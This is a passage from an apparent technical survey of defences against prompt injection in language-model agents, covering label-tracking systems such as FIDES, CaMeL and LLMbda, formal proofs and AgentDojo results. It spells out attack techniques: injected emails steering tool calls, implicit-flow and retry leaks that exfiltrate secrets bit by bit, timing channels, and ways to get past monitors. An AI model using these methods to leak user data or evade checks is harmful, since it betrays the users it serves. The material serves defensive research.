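| o1 | Basic | off | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1 | FIDES | off | 77.5 | 75.0 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
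| o1 | Basic | on | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
| o1 | FIDES | on | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

With policies on, FIDES completed on average about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and about 16 points more with o1. With policies off, variables only make the tasks harder. Completion fell by 6.3 points with o1 but by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or failed to query the quarantined model when it should have. FIDES compares less favourably with an unprotected agent. In banking, for example, o1 completed 96.2% of tasks without any protection and 56.2% with FIDES and its policies.

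Travel is an exception to the overall gain. Its policies allow many calls in an untrusted conversation, so the basic planner loses almost nothing there. In banking, many of the remaining failures are correct refusals under the policy, such as when the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. One banking task, in which the user asked for a new password if there was a suspicious transaction, succeeded by accident. The planner changed the password after seeing a large amount, without reading the hidden description that should have determined whether the transaction was suspicious. No policy blocked the change, because the conversation was still trusted.

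The security tests used an attack that names the agent's tools and tells the model which calls to make. Without policies, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner can still read variables with hostile content. With policies on, no genuine attack succeeded against any planner. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successes against FIDES, but these came from a task whose check counts a requested call as a success even if the policy blocks it.

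The policies behind this result are weaker than the formal ones. Costa and colleagues checked whether the conversation was trusted when the planner chose a consequential call, but ignored the labels of the call's arguments. In the auditor example, the planner's choice of `send_mail` is trusted, so their policy would let the salary file go to the address given in the hostile mail. FIDES can enforce a rule against this, but the rule would also block many honest tasks, such as paying an account number found in a bill. The test was also easier than real use because they marked as untrusted exactly those fields that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, and a company labelling its own mailbox has no such list.

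### Carrying labels from one request to the next

An agent that stores its results can encounter the same hostile text again later. *SPA* gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and store its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. The planner has to find out that a stored invoice exists, but reading it would expose the planner to the hidden instruction.

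*SPA* stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. The description gives the data format, the request that produced the result, and the purpose and meaning that the planner assigned to that step. The planner wrote these notes before the agent opened the invoice, so the attacker could not influence them. On Tuesday, the planner reads only the descriptions and writes a plan that retrieves the invoice. When that step runs, the value returns with its original label. The account number is therefore still untrusted, and the system rejects a plan to pay that account if the payment tool requires trusted input.

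*SPA* finishes checking the plan before any tool runs. If the plan fails, the request ends. The planner gets no explanation or second attempt, so that an attacker cannot use repeated refusals to steer it towards a plan that passes.

Girrens and Wang tested their design, *SPA*, with the small model GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each task into two to five requests.

| Test | Labels enforced | Planner can read stored values | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
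|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | no | no | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | yes | no | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | no | yes | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Several requests | no | no | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests | yes | no | 35.3% | 0.2% |

With single requests, the fixed plan alone stopped all but 4 of 949 attacks. Enforcing the labels stopped those four, which all involved the same banking task, but reduced utility by almost half. About 53% of runs ended when the check rejected the plan, usually because the plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input, as legitimate tasks in AgentDojo very often do.

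The tests provide little evidence about the delayed attacks that motivated *SPA*. Even when later planners could read the stored values, attacks succeeded in only 0.6% of runs. Girrens and Wang attribute this low rate to the attack they tested, which targets current tool results and rarely the planner of a later request. An attacker who deliberately plants an account number for a later request to use might do much better against the version without labels. With labels enforced, later plans retrieved the right stored result in 89.9% of the cases where one existed.

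### Planners that take the policy into account

Some refusals are avoidable. In one Slack task, FIDES's planner listed the channels even though the user had named the channel it needed, and the untrusted list then restricted its later calls. The planner had no information about the policy until a call failed.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the planner's program before it runs. Their extension converts the program into a finite-state model, and an existing model checker tests temporal rules on every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can repair the program. Unlike a runtime monitor, this check can reject a program because it might open an incident ticket and never close it. The model allows a loop to repeat any number of times, so the check may also reject safe programs. *SPA*'s objection to revision is weaker here,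 because no tool has run for this request and the refusal depends only on the program and the rules. In *APPA*, the monitor finds permitted ways to continue instead of the planner, using workflow rules that the developer has registered.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia receives each tool's policy and the conversation's current label. Before it opens a variable, it must explain why it needs to and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. Enforcement is the same as in FIDES, so a bad plan reduces utility but not security. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 35.5% for the basic planner with labels.

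Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual comparison with an undefended agent. They argue that an agent without labels should have to ask the user before consequential actions, as products such as coding assistants already do. Under that rule, the unlabelled agent completed only 24.3% of tasks without user approval. When users could approve as many calls as needed, Prudentia with o4-mini completed 73.2% of tasks with an average total of 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. These counts assume that users approve every call in a successful run and recognise every attack.

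Prudentia can also reduce the number of approvals needed for an emailed to-do list. Suppose a harmless email lists ten tasks, each requiring a consequential call. If the planner opens the email as untrusted text, the user has to approve all ten calls. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which changes its label to trusted, and then carry out the tasks without further prompts. But this moves the user's judgement earlier, before the calls are made. A user approving a payment sees the payee and the amount, whereas a user endorsing an email has to notice any line an attacker planted in the list. If they miss it, the policy treats that line as the user's own instruction.

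## Leaks through control flow, and machine-checked proofs against them

Even if nobody endorses anything, a label can be wrong if the system tracking it misses a flow. Implicit flows are the easiest to miss. They pass information through the choice of which branch of a program runs, not through copied data. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe two leaks of this kind in CaMeL in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, the revised version of *The LLMbda Calculus*. They also define a programming language for agents and prove a limit on what such leaks can reveal in it.

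### The assignment that never ran

Suppose an agent manages a bank account, and an attacker wants to know whether the balance is above some threshold. The direct attempt is one line:

```
if balance > threshold: send_email(ATTACKER, "rich!")
```

CaMeL's interpreter refuses this call. The condition reads a secret, so the interpreter treats everything inside the branch as dependent on that secret. The indirect attempt uses two helper variables, and in outline it looks like this:

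```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(ATTACKER, "rich!")
```

CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. The table follows both variables through the two possible runs.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance at or below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| First two lines | `tmp` = True, public; `rich` = True, public | `tmp` = True, public; `rich` = True, public |
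| `if balance > threshold: tmp = False` | runs: `tmp` = False, secret | skipped: `tmp` = True, public |
| `if tmp: rich = False` | skipped: `rich` = True, public | runs: `rich` = False, public |
| `if rich: send_email(...)` | the email goes out | no email |

The attacker gets an email exactly when the balance is above the threshold, yet `rich` has a public label in both runs. In the run that leaks, `rich` stays True, which reveals something about the balance only because the program would otherwise have changed it. The interpreter never executes that assignment, so it never raises the label.

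Garby and colleagues point out that Fenton described this problem in 1974 and that Denning soon rewrote it as ordinary program code. An email with injected instructions could not add these lines to CaMeL's fixed program. But the lines could come from text that a user pastes into the request, or the planner could write a similar pattern by accident.

One remedy is to raise the label of every variable that either branch could change. This requires analysing the branch that does not run, which is hard if that branch would run code that a model has not yet written. In 2009, Austin and Flanagan introduced a rule that instead stops the run when a program tries to change public data inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the example, this rule stops the first run at `tmp = False`, so neither run sends an email. Anyone who can see that the agent stopped still learns that the balance is above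 the threshold.

### Retries, loop counts and timing

Learning whether a policy blocked a run reveals at most one bit, and most information-flow systems allow a leak of that size. CaMeL's second leak comes from repeating this one-bit leak. Its interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels. When a program fails, the loop has the planner write another and runs it without carrying over any labels, even though the new program may depend on how the last one failed.

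Suppose each attempt tests one binary digit of a salary and makes a forbidden call only if that digit is 1. A salary below 131,072 has at most 17 binary digits, so 17 attempts can reveal all of it. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's developers acknowledge the problem and censor the error messages that pass between attempts, but this censoring has no formal guarantee.

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, describe three more ways for a CaMeL program to leak a secret without copying it:

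- A loop fetches a harmless page once for each unit of a secret number, and the server's access log shows how many requests arrived.
- An error occurs only for certain secret values, so its presence or absence reveals one bit.
- The running time depends on the secret.

For loops, Tallam and Miller suggest a strict mode that blocks state-changing calls, or asks the user to confirm them, whenever the number of repetitions depends on a secret. Fetching a page doesn't change the user's data, so this mode stops the leak in their example only if it also treats outgoing requests as changes. They also suggest capping the number of repetitions or merging the requests into one. For errors, the program can return a result that covers both success and failure, then continue the same way in either case. For timing, it can pad sensitive operations to their longest possible duration. Tallam and Miller did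 not test these measures against an attacker.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a string template. A developer could fix each of these bugs separately, but nobody can prove that none remain, because CaMeL has no formal definition of how labels should spread, only its Python code.

### A programming language for agents

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language built from functions and their applications. Each value has a label, which in the simplest version is a subset of {U, S}, where U means untrusted and S means secret. The empty set means trusted and public, and joining two labels means taking their union. The interpreter also keeps a label for the current position in the program. This label rises inside any branch or function call that depends on labelled data.

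The language adds a few operations to handle conversations with a model and check labels.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `@p` | sends the prompt `p` to the model, then parses the response and runs it as a program |
| `fork e` | runs `e` on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original |
| `clear` | empties the conversation |
| `assert l e` | stops the run unless the value of `e` has a label at or below `l` |
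| `endorse l e` | replaces the integrity part of the value's label with that of `l` |

A conversation has a label too, the join of the labels of everything the program has sent. With these operations, the quarantined model becomes a short piece of program. In simplified notation, the mail assistant could get its summary with

```
summary = fork ( clear; @("Summarise these mails: " + mails) )
```

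The fork copies the conversation, and `clear` empties the copy. Sending the untrusted mails gives the copy the label {U}, which the summary inherits. When the fork ends, the main conversation is unchanged and still has the empty label.

CaMeL and FIDES build this isolation into their architecture. In LLMbda, a programmer can leave it out, but the main conversation then becomes untrusted, and tools that require trusted arguments reject its calls.

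Suppose a hostile mail makes the quarantined model return a program that calls `send_mail`. The interpreter runs this program at the label of the conversation that produced it, so everything the program computes is labelled {U}. An `assert` inside `send_mail` requires a trusted subject and text, so it stops the run. The proof needs no assumption about what the model writes or how the interpreter parses it.

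Because a program can change the conversation, Austin and Flanagan's rule applies to it. In an example from Garby and colleagues, the program tells the model to remember that *x* is false, then tells it to set *x* to true only if a secret is true, and finally has it return *x*. When the secret is true, the interpreter stops at the second message because the conversation is public but the decision to send that message depends on the secret. If the interpreter raised the conversation's label instead, the conversation would still be public when the secret is false, which is the mistake CaMeL makes with `rich`.

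### Noninterference when the model answers at random

Noninterference for a language model has to be defined in terms of probabilities, because the same prompt can produce different responses. If the mail assistant proposes three o'clock in one run and four o'clock in another, the secret may have changed the answer, or the model may have sampled differently. Costa and colleagues treat the model as deterministic, while Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of all results.

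Fix an observer who may see everything labelled *m* or lower. Write C₀ ~ₘ C₁ if two conversations look the same to this observer, and e₀ ~ₘ e₁ if two programs do. Let μ₀(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) be the probabilities that the first and second run finish with a result that looks like *q* to the observer. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, since a run may never finish or a failed check may stop it. The property, called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, is

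if C₀ ~ₘ C₁ and e₀ ~ₘ e₁, then there is an ω with μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1

or in words: if only hidden data differ, the two sets of probabilities must fit under a single set that still adds up to at most 1. Two runs can then differ only to the extent that some of them produce no result.

Suppose the assistant reads a salary and then proposes a meeting time to an outsider. We can compare what it does when the salary is low with two things it might do when the salary is high.

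| Case | Three o'clock | Four o'clock | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High salary, first behaviour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| High salary, second behaviour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first behaviour satisfies the property, because ω can assign 0.5 to each time. The second violates it, because ω would need to assign at least 0.8 to three o'clock and 0.5 to four o'clock, which add up to 1.3.

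Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required equal probabilities among the runs that finish, but found it was wrong. In the example, it would reject the first behaviour too, because five sevenths of the finished runs propose three o'clock when the salary is high and only half do when it is low.

The first behaviour still reveals something. The theory limits this leak with the inequality

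½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ ½ (d₀ + d₁)

where d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that each run produces no result. In the example, both sides equal 0.15. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the probabilities must be identical. The left-hand side covers only finished runs, so it does not count what an outsider could infer from the absence of a proposal. The property also covers only the result and not how long the run takes, so timing leaks remain possible.

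The theorem is that every program in the basic language, without `endorse`, has this property for every *m*, even if a model writes the program while the agent is running. FIDES's explicit secrecy, by contrast, allows secrets to influence which actions the agent takes. Removing one label from the rule for applying functions would weaken LLMbda in the same way.

The proof constructs ω by defining a second way to run programs. It works like the ordinary one until a label rises above *m*, then skips the hidden computation and returns an empty value. Three facts complete the argument:

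1. Skipping never lowers the probability of a result the observer can see, since a hidden computation might have failed to finish and an empty value always arrives.
2. Skipped runs do not depend on hidden data, so both starting points give the same probabilities.
3. These probabilities add up to at most 1.

In 2011, Smith and Alpízar used a similar argument for programs with random choices, cutting the secret parts out of the program text. This does not work for an agent because some of its program text does not exist until the model writes it.

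The retry loop is no longer a gap if it is written as an LLMbda program, because the error message from a failed attempt then carries its label into the next attempt. The bound applies to one run at a time, so an outside program that kept restarting blocked runs would bring the repeated leak back.

### Endorsement that cannot release secrets

If `send_mail` requires a trusted subject and the rule has no exceptions, an agent can never use a category it read in a stranger's mail as the subject of a reply. LLMbda therefore allows exceptions through `endorse`, which a reviewer can find by searching the program. Garby and colleagues contrast this with FIDES's rule for short answers, under which no one can tell from a run whether an admitted value was an intended exception or a leak.

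To state what endorsement may affect, they split each label into an integrity part *i* and a confidentiality part *s*. Endorsing a value labelled (*i*, *s*) to the target (*i′*, *s′*) produces the label

pc ⊔ (i′, s)

where *pc* is the label of the current position. The value keeps its own confidentiality part whatever the target says. Endorsing a secret password to the empty label, for instance, returns the password still marked S.

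The insulated version of the theorem covers the full language, including `endorse`, for any observer whose label *m* has the highest possible integrity part. Trusted and untrusted data are equally visible to such an observer, so only confidentiality matters. Secrets can therefore affect public results only through the termination leak, whatever text the attacker supplies and however often the program endorses it. There is no such guarantee for integrity once a program contains `endorse`, because `endorse` lets untrusted data count as trusted.

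The *pc* in the formula keeps an attacker from endorsing their own data directly. If a hostile email influences the program the model writes, that program runs with an untrusted *pc*, and anything it endorses stays untrusted. However, a chain of endorsements can defeat this protection. If a trusted program first endorses the email's text and then has the model write code from it, that code runs as trusted and its endorsements take effect.

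Garby and colleagues describe a wrapper that marks each endorsed value and refuses to endorse it again. A second wrapper endorses only values from a fixed list, much like FIDES's typed answers. They have not yet formally stated what either wrapper achieves.

### What the Lean proof covers and what it trusts

The definitions, theorems and interpreter are all written in Lean, which narrows the usual gap between a proof about a mathematical model and the software that runs. Garby and colleagues believe theirs is the first program for running language-model agents to have machine-checked security theorems about the program itself.

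The interpreter is an ordinary deterministic function, while the theory concerns probabilities, so connecting them requires a separate theorem. The interpreter looks up the model's responses in what is effectively a table, with one entry for each possible conversation at each step. The theorem states that if all the entries are drawn at random from the model's distribution before the interpreter runs, each result occurs with exactly the probability the theory assigns to it.

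In live use, a network request to the model's provider replaces the book, and Lean does not verify the code that makes the request. The theorem also assumes that each response is a fresh draw from a distribution that depends only on the conversation so far. A service that remembered earlier conversations would break this assumption, and a secret from one conversation could then appear in another that the program had cleared.

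The proof also takes the labels on incoming data and the checks in each tool as given. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all data sources as part of the program. The theory does not yet describe sources that can change while the agent is running, such as a real mailbox.

### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

To test the language in practice, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. Its planner writes a program from the user's request and first tries it on artificial bank data. During this trial, tools that would change something do nothing, and reading a file returns a fixed placeholder. Because no attacker can influence this data, the planner can safely learn from the error messages. It then writes the final program, which runs on the real data without further retries. This program may contain endorsements, which the planner chose before the agent saw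 any real data.

They ran the 144 security cases in AgentDojo's banking suite three times with each of three models. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, both with and without its policies. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish, so its totals are smaller.

| Agent | Model | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
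| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% ± 20.0 | 63.4% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% ± 24.2 | 60.2% | 0 of 432 |
| Randori without `endorse` | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 56.2% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
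| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |

Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and almost twice as many as CaMeL did with them. The first comparison is weak because the suite has only 16 user tasks and the 95% intervals extend about 20 percentage points either way. The second is uneven because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its planner may endorse data. For example, Randori's rule for scheduling a payment requires a trusted amount but not a trusted recipient, so the rule would accept an account number from a hostile file.

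Strict policies reduce TypeGuard's utility as well as CaMeL's. TypeGuard, which enforces similar rules through Haskell's type system, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with policies.

The security figures give little evidence of how much security the labels add, so the case for the labels rests mostly on the theorem. In 97 of the 144 cases, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the program for the user's task would never include, so a plan written in advance usually defeats it without any labels. The other 47 cases account for 423 of Randori's 1,296 runs, including both successful attacks. Even in those cases, CaMeL with its policies off resisted all but 3 of 282 attacks.

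In both successful attacks on Randori, the user tells the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attacker replaces the file's contents with a different payment request. Randori's planner endorses the account number and the amount because it could not carry out the task otherwise. The wrapper for fixed lists would reject the account number because it is not a choice from a short list. The wrapper against chains would allow it because this is the first endorsement.

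A similar task defeated CaMeL's fixed plan when CaMeL's policies were off. Told to follow the instructions in a file precisely, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents decided which branch ran. CaMeL's design allows this because untrusted data cannot add new paths to the program but can select among its existing branches (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). With a branch for every tool, the attacker could choose any tool. This happened in one run with each model, in cases where a plan written in advance should have been enough.

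CaMeL's developers had encountered the same payment task in their own evaluation and placed it outside their threat model. The only other successful attack in that evaluation was an artifact of the benchmark, which counts quoting a planted hotel review word for word as a success.

Garby and colleagues regard the payment task as a limit of information-flow control itself. The user has delegated the decision to the file, and the endorsement in the program records that delegation. As with the to-do list, labels cannot distinguish a planted request from an honest one, and without `endorse`, Randori refused both.

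## Stating which disclosures are allowed

An agent sometimes has to disclose private data to do its job. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times, whoever sends them. The replies depend on the user's private calendar, so the assistant violates noninterference whenever it works as intended. Ordinary software has the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands note in *Declassification* that even a failed login tells an attacker that the password differs from the one they tried.

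### Policies for releasing secrets

Declassification is the deliberate release of secret data. One kind of policy for it, delimited release, lists expressions whose values may become public. In the notation used earlier for noninterference, it requires

if d₁ =ʟ d₂ and f(d₁) = f(d₂) for every listed expression f, then result(d₁) =ʟ result(d₂)

or in words: if two datastores differ only in their secrets and agree on everything the policy releases, the public results must be the same. With an empty list, this is noninterference. If the list contains only the average salary, an outsider must not be able to distinguish salaries of 80,000 and 90,000 from salaries of 84,000 and 86,000.

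A list of allowed disclosures does not determine who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop log up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. An attacker who can choose different digits each time obtains the whole number after a few purchases.

Robust declassification limits the attacker's influence instead. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a short program:

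```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

The program copies the secret `z` to the public variable `y` if `x` is true. An attacker who can set `x` controls whether the program releases a secret, and one who can copy another secret into `z` controls which secret it releases. The declassification is robust only if attackers can do neither. An attacker who interferes with a robust program learns no more than one who only watches it, so a reviewer needs to check only what the program releases when nobody interferes with it.

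The calendar assistant is not robust, because the outsider's email determines whether it sends the calendar. Myers and colleagues relax robustness by allowing endorsement. A programmer could mark the answer to "is this a meeting request?" as trusted, as `endorse` does in LLMbda, and so accept the outsider's influence through that one test. The definition in *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) therefore restricts the attacker only up to the first endorsement in a run.

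An agent's task changes with every request, so someone has to write the list of expressions or choose the endorsements each time. Dongol adds that a release policy describes what the agent may disclose, not what an injection adds.

### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Relative security needs no separate policy because it treats anything the task itself can disclose as intended. It compares the attacked agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. Dongol adapted the idea from research on processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early, a behavior that attacks such as Spectre exploit. In that research, a program is relatively secure if the guessing adds no leaks beyond those that occur when its instructions run in order.

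For a run *r*, let Sec(*r*) be the secrets it reads, Act(*r*) the attacker's inputs and Obs(*r*) what the attacker sees. Two runs leak the pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if

Sec(r₁) = σ₁, Sec(r₂) = σ₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

or in words: the attacker did the same thing both times and could still tell the two secrets apart. The agent is relatively secure if

whenever two runs of the agent leak (σ₁, σ₂), some two runs of the reference agent leak (σ₁, σ₂) too

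Each reference run must start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the agent run it matches. Both reference runs must receive the same emails from the attacker, but these may differ from those the attacked agent received.

In Dongol's Leaky Summariser, the agent looks up the user's account number, reads an email and shows the user a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web address on the attacker's server, with the account number included in the address. In two runs with the same email but different account numbers, the agent requests different addresses. The reference agent never makes an outside request, whatever the email contains, so no pair of its runs can match this leak, and the summariser is not relatively secure.

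In Meeting Reply, the user lets the agent send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email contains the instruction "send your calendar" but no meeting request, and the agent obeys. The reference agent would send nothing in response to that email, but it would send the calendar in response to a genuine meeting request, which the attacker could have written. The injection therefore reveals nothing the attacker couldn't have obtained that way, so the agent is relatively secure against it, even though the agent acted without the user's authorisation.

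Reset Code gives the same agent access to a private password-reset code. The email now asks for the calendar and the code. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so sending it is a leak.

Another of Dongol's agents, Tagged Branch, has a two-model design with tags like CaMeL's. Its plan queries the quarantined model about an email and some private notes, then sends the outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so the message passes the tag check, but a hostile email can make the answer depend on the notes. Dongol models only CaMeL's normal mode. In CaMeL's strict mode, which is meant to close this leak, the tags also account for the influence of branches.

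| Property | Meeting Reply | Tagged Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | rejects | rejects |
| Delimited release | accepts if the policy lists the calendar | rejects under the task's policy |
| Robust declassification | rejects unless the programmer endorses the test | rejects unless the programmer endorses the test |
| Explicit secrecy | rejects | accepts |
| Relative security | accepts | rejects |

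Relative security limits only what an injection adds to the plan's own disclosures. A companion theorem limits the total disclosure. If the reference agent reveals at most some function δ of the secrets, such as the calendar, then a relatively secure agent also reveals at most δ. As with robust declassification, a reviewer can therefore check the plan without considering attacks.

### Why a fence works, and where it must go

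The fence theorem requires that, at the first untrusted read, the monitor revoke every tool an injection can call and never grant it back. Dongol proves the theorem by comparing the attacked agent with the reference agent step by step. When the model attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and the reference agent takes no step. The denied call changes neither the monitor's state nor anything the attacker sees. The two agents take all other steps together, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order from each.

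This argument fails if the injection can do more than request a call. In Poisoned Variable, the plan sends the outsider's email back to the outsider, so the monitor has to leave `send` available. The injected text acts as a small program that overwrites the stored email with a secret, which the plan then sends to the outsider. Running injected programs in a sandbox that discards their changes restores the guarantee, provided the fence also blocks further reads. Otherwise the program could leak information about the secret through which of two pages it requests from the attacker's server.

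The position of the fence also matters. Dongol compares three plans that revoke `send` themselves. Late Fence reads the hostile email, then a secret, then revokes the tool, so the model can send the secret before the tool is revoked. Middle Fence revokes the tool between the two reads, which protects the secret, but the model can still send private data that was already in memory. Only Early Fence, which revokes the tool before reading the email, is secure against every single-call injection. A barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough on a processor, but an injection brings its own leaking call, which the model may make at any time after reading it.

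An assistant that handles one email after another eventually needs its tools restored. In Stale Loop, the next trusted input restores `send` while the previous hostile email is still in the conversation, and the model then follows that email's instructions. Session Loop restores `send` only when it starts a new session with an empty conversation. Dongol proves Session Loop secure for loops that run forever, provided the model cannot keep obeying injections indefinitely.

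He also modelled attacks that others had reported. One was the public-repository attack on coding assistants described earlier, in which the agent publishes the private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the repository). Revoking the pull-request tool when the agent first reads untrusted data stops the attack, but also blocks any pull request the user wanted. In another attack, a malicious tool server hides an instruction in a tool's description, and the agent sends the user's mail to the attacker through a trusted server. To prevent this, the monitor has to revoke everything except mail to the recipient the user chose. Revoking only the malicious server's tools is not enough, because the mail goes through the trusted server.

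### Approving a tool or an exact message

Approvals let the agent send something after it has read untrusted text. Suppose the agent reads an email and the user approves its planned reply. If the approval permits the next `send` call with any arguments, an injected call can use the approval before the reply is sent. The attacker then receives private data, and the monitor refuses the user's own reply because the approval has already been used. A limit of one outgoing message has the same weakness, unless the agent sends its planned message before it reads anything untrusted.

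If the user approves a call's exact arguments, an injected call succeeds only when it sends the approved reply. As long as the model does not obey injections forever, every approved reply is sent and nothing else is. The system is then secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of messages.

A small leak remains if the attacker can measure time. Suppose the injection asks the model to send a private value. If the value happens to equal the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the reply leaves one step early. Otherwise the reply leaves at its usual time, so the attacker learns whether the value equals the reply. Dongol proves that the agent is insecure if the attacker can observe timing and secure otherwise.

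### The verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol analysed 25 small agents of this kind, each reduced to the steps that matter for one security question. Ten are secure, nine leak, and whether the other six are secure depends on a further condition. For six of the ten secure agents, including Meeting Reply, the proof covers only the injected emails he modelled.

Spotlighting is a defence that marks untrusted text and asks the model not to obey it. Every reversible marking fails against the worst possible model, which can undo the marking and obey the text anyway. The agent is secure if the model always respects the marking, but the proof can only assume that it does.

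The Isabelle development has 89 theory files and roughly 31,600 lines. Dongol generated the theorems and proofs with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and Isabelle checked every proof. A proof assistant cannot check whether a definition expresses the intended idea, so he also compared each definition and theorem in the paper with its formal counterpart.

### Leaks and harms that the definition accepts

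A monitor that blocks everything is relatively secure, and the monitor in Dongol's tagged two-model plan comes close to doing so. It keeps the private notes secret by blocking any message computed from them, which also prevents the agent from ever sending an honest reply.

A large disclosure can also satisfy the definition because the task allows a small one. Suppose an outsider may guess a four-digit code, and the plan is to tell them whether the guess is right. An injection makes the agent send the whole code. For any two codes, there is a guess that the reference agent would answer differently depending on which code is the real one. For example, guessing 1111 distinguishes 1111 from 2222. The agent is therefore relatively secure, even though an honest answer to one guess reveals at most one bit and the injection reveals the whole code.

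Delimited release has a similar weakness. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a policy lets a program publish a password's hash, it also lets the program publish the password itself when no other password has the same hash.

Dongol's remedy, uniform relative security, requires a fixed rule that determines the reference agent's input from the attacker's input alone, so the guess cannot depend on the codes. For any two codes that differ from the guess, the reference agent answers "no" to both, while the attacked agent sends both in full and therefore violates the property. The fence theorem guarantees this stronger property too.

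Dongol's definition that ignores timing can miss leaks through the number of messages, because it compares only runs in which the same number of messages reach the attacker between reads. Suppose the monitor allows requests to one newsletter page, and an injection makes the agent request that page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor blocks the forbidden request, so an attacker who sees whether a request went out learns the secret. The definition never compares these two runs, but the version that accounts for timing detects the leak.

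Removing a permission can make a secure agent insecure. If the agent's plan already sends a secret to an outsider, an injection that sends it to them by another route discloses nothing new. But if the monitor blocks the plan's message, the reference agent no longer reveals the secret, so the injected message becomes a leak.

Relative security does not cover hijacking that leaks no information. For example, an injection could make the assistant delete next week's appointments without revealing anything to the attacker, and the theorem gives no protection against such an attack.

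### The argument from contextual integrity

Under relative security, whatever the plan discloses counts as intended, even if the user should never have shared their calendar with strangers. Under contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the norms of the situation. A norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition for passing it on, such as consent.

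*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends this theory from disclosures to actions. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and claims that the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false. A defence that prevents emails from influencing payments blocks the refund in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always invent a context that makes a forbidden action look proper, and that stricter rules will block some proper actions.

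Their theorem concerns two situations that look identical to the agent. The action is proper in the first but not in the second, where an attacker has faked the evidence. If *p* is the probability that the agent acts on this evidence, then

P(acts in the second situation) + P(refuses in the first) = p + (1 − p) = 1

so at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. A monitor that always refuses sets *p* to zero and blocks every genuine refund. A fence pays this price for each tool it revokes.

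The calculation is simple, but the result depends on whether such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the theorem does not prove that one exists in every deployment, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the department head records approvals in a system that only they can write to, the monitor can look up the refund there and tell the two situations apart. In Myers and colleagues' terms, the lookup is a reason for the program to endorse the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, however, that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, but the theorem does not prove this.

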